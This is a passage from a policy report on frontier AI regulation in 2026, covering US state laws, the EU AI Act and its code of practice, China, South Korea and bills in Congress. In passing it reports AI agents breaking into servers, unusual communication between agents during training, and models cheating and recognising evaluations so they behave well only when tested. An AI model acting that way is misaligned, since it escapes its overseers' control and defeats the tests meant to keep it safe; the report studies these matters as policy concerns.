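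Supporters reply that Congress has had years to act. Pritzker said at the signing that Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass similar legislation. Supporters add that the three laws hardly differ. Davis Wright Tremaine describes them as "a de facto national compliance standard", and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed this way of reaching a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". Both OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, according to the Daily Herald, and only five senators and no representatives voted against it. The companies' support is good evidence that they find the laws tolerable, but it doesn't prove that the laws are good, since the leading developers were already publishing frameworks and the laws require little more of them.

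The objection that state laws create a patchwork is weak for the frontier laws as they stand. None of them forbids what another requires, so a developer can comply with all three by following the strictest rule on each point: a detailed framework, reports within 72 hours and a yearly audit. A few companies that each earn more than $500 million a year bear the cost.

The objection could become stronger, because New York's office may write rules that other states don't share and each legislature can amend its own law. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that California lawmakers opened their new session in December with bills on AI that improves itself and on independent oversight of frontier developers. If one state limited how a model may be trained, a developer would have to change the model for everyone, move the work elsewhere or leave the state's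 market, rather than just file another form.

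## Binding law in the European Union, China and South Korea

Fines under the EU's AI Act can be far larger than those under the US state laws. A developer with $50 billion in worldwide turnover could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion, and the European Commission could order the developer to withdraw its model from the market. The Commission has had these powers since August 2026 and is considering whether to open cases against OpenAI and Anthropic. China controls which generative AI services companies may offer to the public, and South Korea has had safety rules for very large models since January 2026.

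### What the AI Act requires of developers

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, a year before the European Commission could enforce them. Models put on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission says the duties apply to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

The EU rules have two tiers. The first covers all general-purpose models, usually those trained with more than 10²³ operations. The second adds duties for models with systemic risk, which is presumed above 10²⁵ operations. The first four duties in the table come from the European Commission's *Article 53*, and the others come from Article 55.

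| Duty | What the developer must do | Which models |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Record how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and show this to regulators on request | All, with an open-source exception |
| Information for other companies | Explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it | All, with an open-source exception |
| Copyright policy | Respect copyright holders' refusals to let AI train on their work | All |
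| Training summary | Publish a summary of the training data on an official template | All |
| Evaluation | Test the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attacks | Systemic risk |
| Risk management | Assess and reduce systemic risks from developing, selling or using the model | Systemic risk |
| Incident reports | Track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" | Systemic risk |
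| Security | Protect the model and its hardware from attackers | Systemic risk |

The open-source exception applies to models that anyone may use, change and share, and whose weights are public, unless the model poses systemic risk.

Systemic risk is broader than the catastrophic risk covered by the US state laws. The definition in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* includes foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole" that can spread at scale. A developer in the second tier may therefore have to consider large-scale manipulation or discrimination.

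The developer assesses its own model and can release it without approval, so these rules do not amount to licensing. The Commission can intervene before or after the release, but it must act on its own initiative.

### What the Commission can do

Its powers over model developers build on one another:

1. It asks for documents and information.
2. If these are insufficient, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it evaluates the model itself or appoints independent experts to do so.
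3. It requests changes. These can include new safeguards, limits on the model's availability, or a withdrawal from the market.
4. It fines the developer up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The second figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million.

The Act calls the first and third steps requests, but a company can't safely refuse them. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* allows fines for companies that intentionally or negligently ignore a request, supply misleading information or deny access to a model. A developer can also offer to reduce a risk, and the Commission can make that offer binding by a formal decision. This makes a promise binding much faster than a US deception case does.

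*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission, when evaluating a model, demand access to its weights, its source code and the computers that host it, even beyond the access the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. No published rule gives US officials similar access under the August 2026 review.

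The same regulation allows interim measures in urgent cases. If the Commission finds preliminary evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. This is the closest EU equivalent to the export-control letter that took Anthropic's models offline in June, though the Commission must identify an apparent breach of a published law.

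Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply and give it access to the evidence. The Commission must act within five years of the conduct, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The company can then challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

Staffing may limit these powers more than the law does. According to an article by Pisonero Hernández, 40 of the 140 staff members of the European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety. This team has to oversee dozens of developers.

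### The code of practice

The duties in Article 55 are short and general. "State of the art" testing, for example, could mean almost anything. The Commission therefore had independent experts draft a code of practice, with comments from developers, researchers and civil society groups, and published it in July 2025. It has three chapters:

- **Transparency** gives developers a standard form for documenting a model.
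- **Copyright** covers matters such as how developers collect data from websites and handle complaints.
- **Safety and Security** applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers must write a safety framework, decide in advance which risks they will not accept, and normally send the AI Office a report on each model before releasing it. They must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

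Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no major Chinese developer. The European Commission says most relevant developers have signed.

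Signing the code makes a developer's dealings with the Commission more predictable. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission said it would focus on whether signatories follow the code and might count their commitments in their favor when setting a fine. Signing doesn't fully protect a company, because the Act lets developers "rely on" the code to demonstrate compliance but doesn't presume that they comply.

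A company that does not sign the code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The guidelines suggest that the company compare its measures with the code and explain any gaps. They also warn that it may get more requests for information and access, because the AI Office will know less about how it works. Meta therefore does not have to follow the code's wording, but it has the same legal duties as its rivals and will find it harder to prove that it meets them.

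This arrangement comes closer than SB 53 to Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, because a public authority judges the company's own rules.

### One incident under both routes

Suppose Tamarisk sells a model with systemic risk in the EU. On 1 March the company learns that agents running on the model have broken into a Dutch company's servers and copied customer records.

If Tamarisk has signed the code, it must send the AI Office a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, which means by 6 March. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Deadlines for other incidents range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some injuries. The Commission has published a template for the reports, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU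 AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

If Tamarisk has not signed, the process is less certain:

1. It writes its own reporting procedure, which might allow 15 days for any incident, and explains to the AI Office why this is adequate.
2. It reports the break-in on 16 March.
3. The Commission decides whether that was "without undue delay". It will probably ask why Tamarisk needed 15 days when signatories manage with five.
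4. If the answer doesn't persuade the Commission, it can request a faster procedure and may fine Tamarisk for the late report.

Tamarisk might also argue that it had nothing to report. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental rights law, and doesn't list cyberattacks. The theft of personal data probably counts as a breach of rights, but a break-in that exposed only technical files might not. A signatory would find that argument much harder to make, since the code lists cybersecurity breaches.

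### Missing standards and the simplification package

The code is a stopgap until European standards bodies write harmonised standards, as the Act provides. These are technical standards that the EU officially recognizes. Under Article 40, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a model that meets such a standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. This is stronger protection than the code offers, so whoever writes the standards will have considerable influence over what the Act means in practice.

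Developers of general-purpose models still had no harmonised standard to follow in early December 2026, 16 months after their duties began. Standards for high-risk AI systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, are late too. The European Commission originally wanted those by April 2025, and in November 2025 it cited their absence as a reason to amend the AI Act. If standards bodies refuse a request or miss its deadline, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself. Developers who follow these are presumed to comply with the requirements they cover, as they would be if they followed harmonised standards.

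The amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. They delayed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for regulated products. The unofficial guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* found that the amendments rolled back none of the duties for general-purpose models, and the official text of Article 53 shows no amendments.

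The package did change who supervises products that developers build on their own models. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office alone now oversees most of them, in place of national authorities. A developer that sells both a model and a chatbot based on it will usually deal with one regulator. The AI Office can also now impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. According to the unofficial guide, these penalties apply to model developers, but Article 75 is about AI systems, so they more likely apply to the chatbot than to the model underneath.

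### The first requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

Until August 2026 the AI Office relied on cooperation. Mätzler, drawing on his experience representing developers, describes its approach in that period as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, the Office sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 developers received them, according to *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), Zhang Ying's article for the Chinese business site Huxiu.

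OpenAI and Anthropic attracted particular attention because of the summer's break-ins. Both had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). This step from voluntary disclosure to formal requests is roughly how the enforcement pyramid is supposed to work. On 9 October the Commission also convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on loss of control (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

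Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or be delayed until January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The European Commission would say only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It had not found either company in breach or fined any developer under the rules for general-purpose models. In November, civil society groups urged EU leaders to back full enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

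### Whether the research exemption covers test incidents

Some lawyers think the Commission has no case because the break-ins happened during testing. Zhang sets out the reasoning, which runs as follows:

1. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".
2. The duties fall on providers, meaning companies that place a model on the EU market.
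3. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies it there for distribution or use.
4. A model in an internal test has not reached that point.
5. The duties to assess risk and report incidents therefore don't yet apply to it.

The argument fits the wording of the definition well, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act's general rules on scope contain the same exclusion. If the argument is right, the Act does not cover the period in which a developer may know least about what its model can do. Zhang writes that in May, two months before the break-in, OpenAI's staff noticed unusual communication between agents but let training continue.

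Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that "may stem from the development" of a model, a requirement that would mean little if development were always exempt. The exemption also ends when a model goes on sale, so it wouldn't cover a test of a model that customers were already using. The European Commission explains that a model can also count as being on the market when its developer builds it into a system for its own use. The exception for purely internal processes doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. It is still unclear whether an experiment counts as use in this sense.

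The Commission's best argument probably rests on the word "development", but it may help only once a model is on the market. The Commission could then say that the developer's risk assessment should have covered the earlier tests. The exemption looks strong for a model that never leaves the company. SB 53 does not have this gap for large developers, because it requires them to report on internal use.

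It is also unclear which incidents the Act requires companies to report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI informed the AI Office of the break-in, so no one has had to test whether the Act required it to. Only the Court of Justice can settle either question, and that could take years.

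### China's filing system

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. They bind companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, but not companies that only develop or use a model internally. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, which officials take to include most public chatbots, the company must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The tests focus largely on content, including political content. An official technical standard calls for at least 1,000 sampled test questions, with acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. The standard is formally voluntary, but a company that ignored it would struggle to complete the filing it needs to launch properly. The filing requirement therefore works much like licensing for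 public services. If a company breaks the rules, regulators can warn it, order corrections, suspend the service or impose penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws. They can also have noncompliant foreign services blocked. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI.

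### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It binds companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it, including foreign companies whose conduct affects Korean users or the Korean market. Developers of the most advanced systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Companies must also tell users when a service relies on generative AI, and large foreign companies need a representative in Korea. If a developer neglects the safety duties, the ministry investigates and orders it to correct or stop the violation, and can fine it only if it disobeys. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least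 the first year. That amount is trivial for a frontier developer, so an order to stop is a far more serious threat.

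## Bills before the US Congress

The EU, China and South Korea have rules for general-purpose models, but none of the proposals in the US Congress had become law by early December 2026. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire. The proposals differ on who should test models, who may block a release, and how much state law to override. The most detailed bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a dangerous model for 90 days at a time.

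### What the White House asked Congress to do

In 2025, Congress argued mostly about whether to stop states from regulating AI. After the Senate rejected a moratorium on state regulation in July, House leaders considered adding a similar one to the annual defense bill but gave up in December. Neither proposal included federal rules for frontier models in exchange.

In March 2026 the White House published its National Policy Framework, a short list of recommendations for legislation. It asked Congress to override state laws that unduly burden AI development, but to leave states free to enforce general laws, such as those that protect children. It also advised against creating a new federal body to regulate AI, preferring existing agencies and industry-led standards. Developers would have faced few new federal duties under these recommendations.

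Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, objected to the renewed threat to state laws. In a statement from his office, he likened the framework to the administration's cybersecurity strategy, which he called "several pages of broad goals, all of them short on substance". Within four months, members of both parties had written bills that went much further than the framework.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

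On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The 269-page draft also covers jobs, cybersecurity and research. Its frontier rules resemble California's SB 53, with the same compute and revenue thresholds. But it would also have private auditors, licensed by CAISI, judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry objections to the audits and data-sharing duties.

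Most of the public criticism concerned preemption. For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though not laws on their use. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said this would displace a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" rather than displaced, but the draft did not make that distinction. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would turn the current floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling.

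The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and introduced the frontier portion on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill, according to a release reproduced by Capitol Releases. In another release reproduced there, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he wanted some flaws fixed.

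The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers, and each adds duties to those below it:

- **Frontier developers** have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report on each new model by the time they release it, and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
- **Large frontier developers** have also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. They must register, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow it.
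- **Very large frontier developers** have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. They must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization", which judges whether their precautions are good enough.

The spending tests are close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan recommended, but a developer must also meet the revenue test. A laboratory that had raised billions of dollars and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, however dangerous its models were. Officials couldn't fix this by regulation, because the bill lets them raise the thresholds but not lower them. This is a poor design because smaller models keep catching up with larger ones.

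The bill is clearly stronger than the state laws in two respects. First, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company could no longer comply with a framework that promises almost nothing. Second, "loss of control" of a model would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. California said that the July break-in at Hugging Face fell below its reporting threshold, but the incident would probably have met the bill's threshold.

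### How licensed verifiers would work

A verifier must show the Commerce Department that it is independent of the AI industry and has a sound plan for assessing risk. It then examines the developer's records, systems and staff, as well as how the developer uses unreleased models internally. At least every six months, it reports to the developer and the government at the same time.

If the verifier recommends changes, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about them. The verifier then has a week to give its opinion of that response, and the developer must send the opinion to the government. The bill doesn't directly require the developer to make the changes, although Commerce could write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

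The verifier has to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model will produce $50 billion in benefits and might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. The model passes if the chance of disaster is one in a thousand, which makes the expected loss $1 billion, but fails if the chance is one in ten, which makes it $100 billion. Nobody can yet estimate such chances reliably, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

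Verifiers would also have mixed incentives. Developers choose their own verifiers, which may make verifiers reluctant to offend them. The bill protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. The main check is that Commerce must revoke a verifier's license if models it approved prove to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had warned about the problem and the developer ignored the warning. The threat of revocation could work well for failures that come to light early, but revoking a license is little use after a disaster.

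The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have a year after the first suitable license to hire a verifier. If the rules took the full 180 days, a bill enacted in January 2027 wouldn't require verification until at least mid-2028.

The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, though every other under secretary in the department needs it. Another post on the forum, *Congress moves at tech pace*, criticizes the sponsors for dropping the June draft's whistleblower protections. Employees could report an incident confidentially to the government, but the bill wouldn't stop their employer from firing them for it.

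### Emergency orders to stop a model

The June draft's list of contents has no section on emergency orders. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Suppose the Secretary comes to suspect that a model from Tamarisk, the fictional developer, can help terrorists make a biological weapon:

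1. On 1 March the Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately. Tamarisk normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close, and must explain why in writing.
2. Tamarisk has until 11 March to request a hearing. Commerce holds the hearing itself, but must show Tamarisk the information it relied on and prove that the evidence is adequate.
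3. The Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide, which means until 10 April.
4. The provisional order lapses on 15 April, 45 days after it began, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order that sets out the facts and reasons. The Secretary can't simply issue a second provisional order on the same facts.
5. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but must make a new finding each time.

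Tamarisk can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court can overturn the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but not merely because the judge weighs the danger differently. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

This procedure is much fairer than the export-control letter that took two Anthropic models offline in June. The Secretary would have to notify Congress within three days of any order and publish final orders, with redactions where necessary. But until a final order replaced a provisional one, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to it. The Secretary could therefore keep Tamarisk's model offline on a preliminary judgment for 45 days, more than twice as long as Anthropic's models were offline.

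The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other restriction imposed on that ground. This would prevent some uses of old statutes, but perhaps not another action like the one in June. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak had exposed only minor flaws, far below the bill's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Officials could instead cite an ordinary export concern, which the clause doesn't cover.

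### Senate bills that rely on government testers

Senators have mostly proposed that federal agencies do the testing. In 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced S. 2938. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* explains that the bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to submit their models before putting them on the market, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day if they didn't comply.

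Senator Warner announced the Secure AI Development Act, S. 5061, on 21 July 2026 as part of a package on AI. It would make developers register frontier models and give the National Security Agency the weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. The bill's text (U.S. Senate, 2026) has no compute threshold. It covers any model that performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or that could be modified to do so. A board based at NIST would develop the tests for deciding which models the bill covers.

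The NSA could not stop a release under that bill. It would share guidance with the developer, which, unusually, would have to hand over its most valuable secret for testing but could ignore the findings and the guidance. King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* describes the result as a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime.

By September Warner was promoting another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. It would create a safety board in the Commerce Department and require access to models at least 45 days before release. The White House asks for at most 30 days of access before release in its voluntary review. Under the bill, developers would also have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours in some cases.

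The proposal with the best prospects that month had no published text. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating it with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks. The bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block some unsafe models, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court.

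A duty of care could require more of a developer than any safety framework, since the developer might follow its own framework fully and still take too little care. Developers would also be less certain of what the law required, at least until regulators or courts had decided some cases.

Other members responded to the Hugging Face break-in with their own bills. Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act within days of the break-in (*The Framework Podcast*, 2026).

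### The main proposals compared

| Proposal | Which models or developers? | Who gets access? | Who can block a model? | Penalties | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 (2025) | Models above 10²⁶ operations | The Energy Department | Developers can't sell a model without submitting it for testing | At least $1 million a day | No override reported |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for developers earning over $500 million a year | Licensed private auditors | No emergency power listed | Up to $1 million a day | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
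| Warner's S. 5061 (July 2026) | Models with dangerous capabilities | The NSA, at least 21 days before release | Nobody, since the NSA only gives guidance | At least $100,000 a day | No override reported |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with three tiers of developer | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Overrides rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date |
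| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune talks (September 2026) | The most advanced models | In dispute | The federal government, subject to challenge in court | No published terms | Overrides state AI laws, with no published terms |

### Legislation drafted by Anthropic

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would need no license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic called the wording on this point "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

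Anthropic's draft differs from the FRONTIER Act's emergency power mainly in the order of events. The Act lets the Secretary stop a model first, and a court may review the decision weeks later, whereas the draft would keep the model available until the government had persuaded a judge. Anthropic had good reason to want that protection after losing two products at ninety minutes' notice, but a dangerous model could do a lot of harm while lawyers prepared their evidence.

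In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed more demanding rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. None of the main bills in Congress contains such a waiting period. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is shaping the rules for its own benefit.

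### Where the negotiators disagree

Klobuchar said that any agreement must make developers work with government experts to verify and test models. The FRONTIER Act gives the government private verifiers' reports and supporting materials but doesn't have officials test the models. Government testers can use classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, and they don't depend on the developer for business. Private verifiers could probably hire scarce experts more easily, since they aren't bound by federal pay scales. Congress could use both, for example by having agencies run weapons-related tests and private firms review companies' internal controls.

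The Senate negotiators agreed in principle that the government should be able to stop some models, but they were still discussing how much power it should have. The agreement is a big change from the March framework and from the voluntary review under Order 14409. An official who can block a model without waiting for a court hearing can respond to a real emergency within hours, but can also punish a company for political reasons. Whether Congress requires a hearing first depends on whether it fears a slow response or political abuse more.

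The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act say they narrowed its preemption of state law, and its scope is narrower. It covers only the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general consumer laws. However, the FRONTIER Act's preemption has no end date, while the June draft's would have ended after three years. If Congress later neglected the federal rules, states would not automatically regain the power to regulate the areas covered.

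It is also unclear which state laws the bill would displace. It bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new" substantive obligations, which might be read to spare laws already in force, but *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the sponsors' summary lists the California, New York and Illinois acts among those displaced. State attorneys general could still sue developers, but under the federal rules. California's protections for whistleblowers would probably survive, since they don't fall within any of the three subjects. A state could perhaps also ban a dangerous training method outright, because a ban is neither a disclosure rule nor an audit requirement. That would be odd, since a ban would burden developers far more than filing a form in several states.

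### The objection of 29 September

By mid-September, Hawley and Blumenthal were asking congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*). The senators negotiating with Thune disagreed about how far to go, but their bill was still the most likely way for Congress to act that year, according to Gold (2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*).

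Warner tried to bypass the talks, arguing that AI safety couldn't wait (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*). On 29 September he asked the Senate to pass his September bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips debate and a recorded vote but can be stopped by a single senator. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office. Two days later Warner promised to keep pushing the bill and said he expected Congress to be away until after the elections on 3 November (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

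Cruz had reason to object regardless of the bill's details. He was negotiating a rival bill that he said dealt with catastrophic biological and nuclear risks, and his committee would normally amend such a bill before the Senate voted. But he had canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety, so Warner could reasonably conclude that the normal process might take too long. The objection doesn't show how a full vote would have gone, because senators often make these requests mainly to put opponents on record.

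The Cruz talks were also in trouble. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported the same day that it was unclear whether the negotiators could introduce a bill before the election. Six companies also signed the White House accord that day, giving opponents of legislation a voluntary alternative to cite.

### After the November elections

By early December, a month after the elections, Congress had not passed a frontier AI bill. The FRONTIER Act was in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Its sponsors could still try to attach it to a larger bill that Congress had to pass, but they had little time left.

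On 3 January 2027 the FRONTIER Act, S. 2938 and both of Warner's bills lapse. Members can reintroduce the same text the next day, but it gets a new number and starts again in committee. The Great American AI Act draft and the Senate negotiators' unpublished terms have no formal status, so they do not lapse and work on them can continue. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so any new version will probably need support from both parties.

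New York's and Illinois's frontier laws take effect on 1 January, two days before this Congress ends. Because of the delay, the next Congress will decide whether preemption should replace three state laws that developers already have to follow.

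## The case for voluntary standards, premise by premise

Opponents of the bills before Congress differ in what they want. David Sacks, who was the White House AI czar until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science advisers, comes close to wanting no new law at all. When Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown, he wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence "is for you to agree not to build it" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

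Others want no new law yet. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) recommends "strategic forbearance", meaning that officials enforce existing laws while they gather evidence on whether new ones would help. Thierer (2025), in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, made a similar case to the House weeks before it voted for the moratorium on state AI laws. A third group accepts a law if it mainly requires disclosure, as California's SB 53 does.

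Their arguments draw on five premises:

1. The science of testing AI models is too young for anyone to know what a law should require.
2. Companies and standards bodies can revise voluntary standards faster than legislators can amend statutes.
3. Compulsory rules cost small and open-weight developers the most, and slow a country down against its rivals, above all China.
4. Existing law and the fear of a bad reputation already punish companies that cause harm.
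5. Large companies shape compulsory rules to keep competitors out.

### Whether testing is too immature for law

ICLE argues that a government that regulates early gives up the chance to write a better rule later. Economists call the value of that chance option value. Suppose a testing rule would cost $100 million, would be hard to repeal, and has an even chance of preventing $300 million of harm. Enacting it now has an average net benefit of $50 million. If officials wait a year, learn whether the test works, and enact the rule only if it does, the average rises to $100 million. Waiting is therefore better unless the delay causes more than $50 million of expected harm.

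Current tests do have serious flaws. In one test of agents that use websites, one combination of model and supporting software cost $1,577 to run and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42% (Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*). Such tests measure the model together with its supporting software and the computing the tester allows, so a law that set a passing score would have to specify all three. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models are starting to cheat more and to recognize when someone is evaluating them (Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026)). A model that behaves well only during tests could pass a legally required one and still be dangerous.

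But a bad test is just as bad when a company runs it voluntarily. Most frontier laws also avoid prescribing tests. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their own, and the EU's AI Act requires up-to-date methods, so developers can adopt better tests without waiting for an amendment. Supporters of voluntary standards can reply that a vague duty lets a regulator insist on whichever tests it knows. This worry is reasonable in the EU, where the European Commission judges whether a developer's methods are adequate, but not in California, where no agency approves them.

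The option-value argument also depends on how dangerous it is to wait. If waiting a year added a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, the expected loss would be $1 billion, far more than the $50 million that waiting gains in the example. Sacks would dispute such odds. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in September, in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. People who agree about the state of testing can therefore still disagree about waiting because they assess the risk differently.

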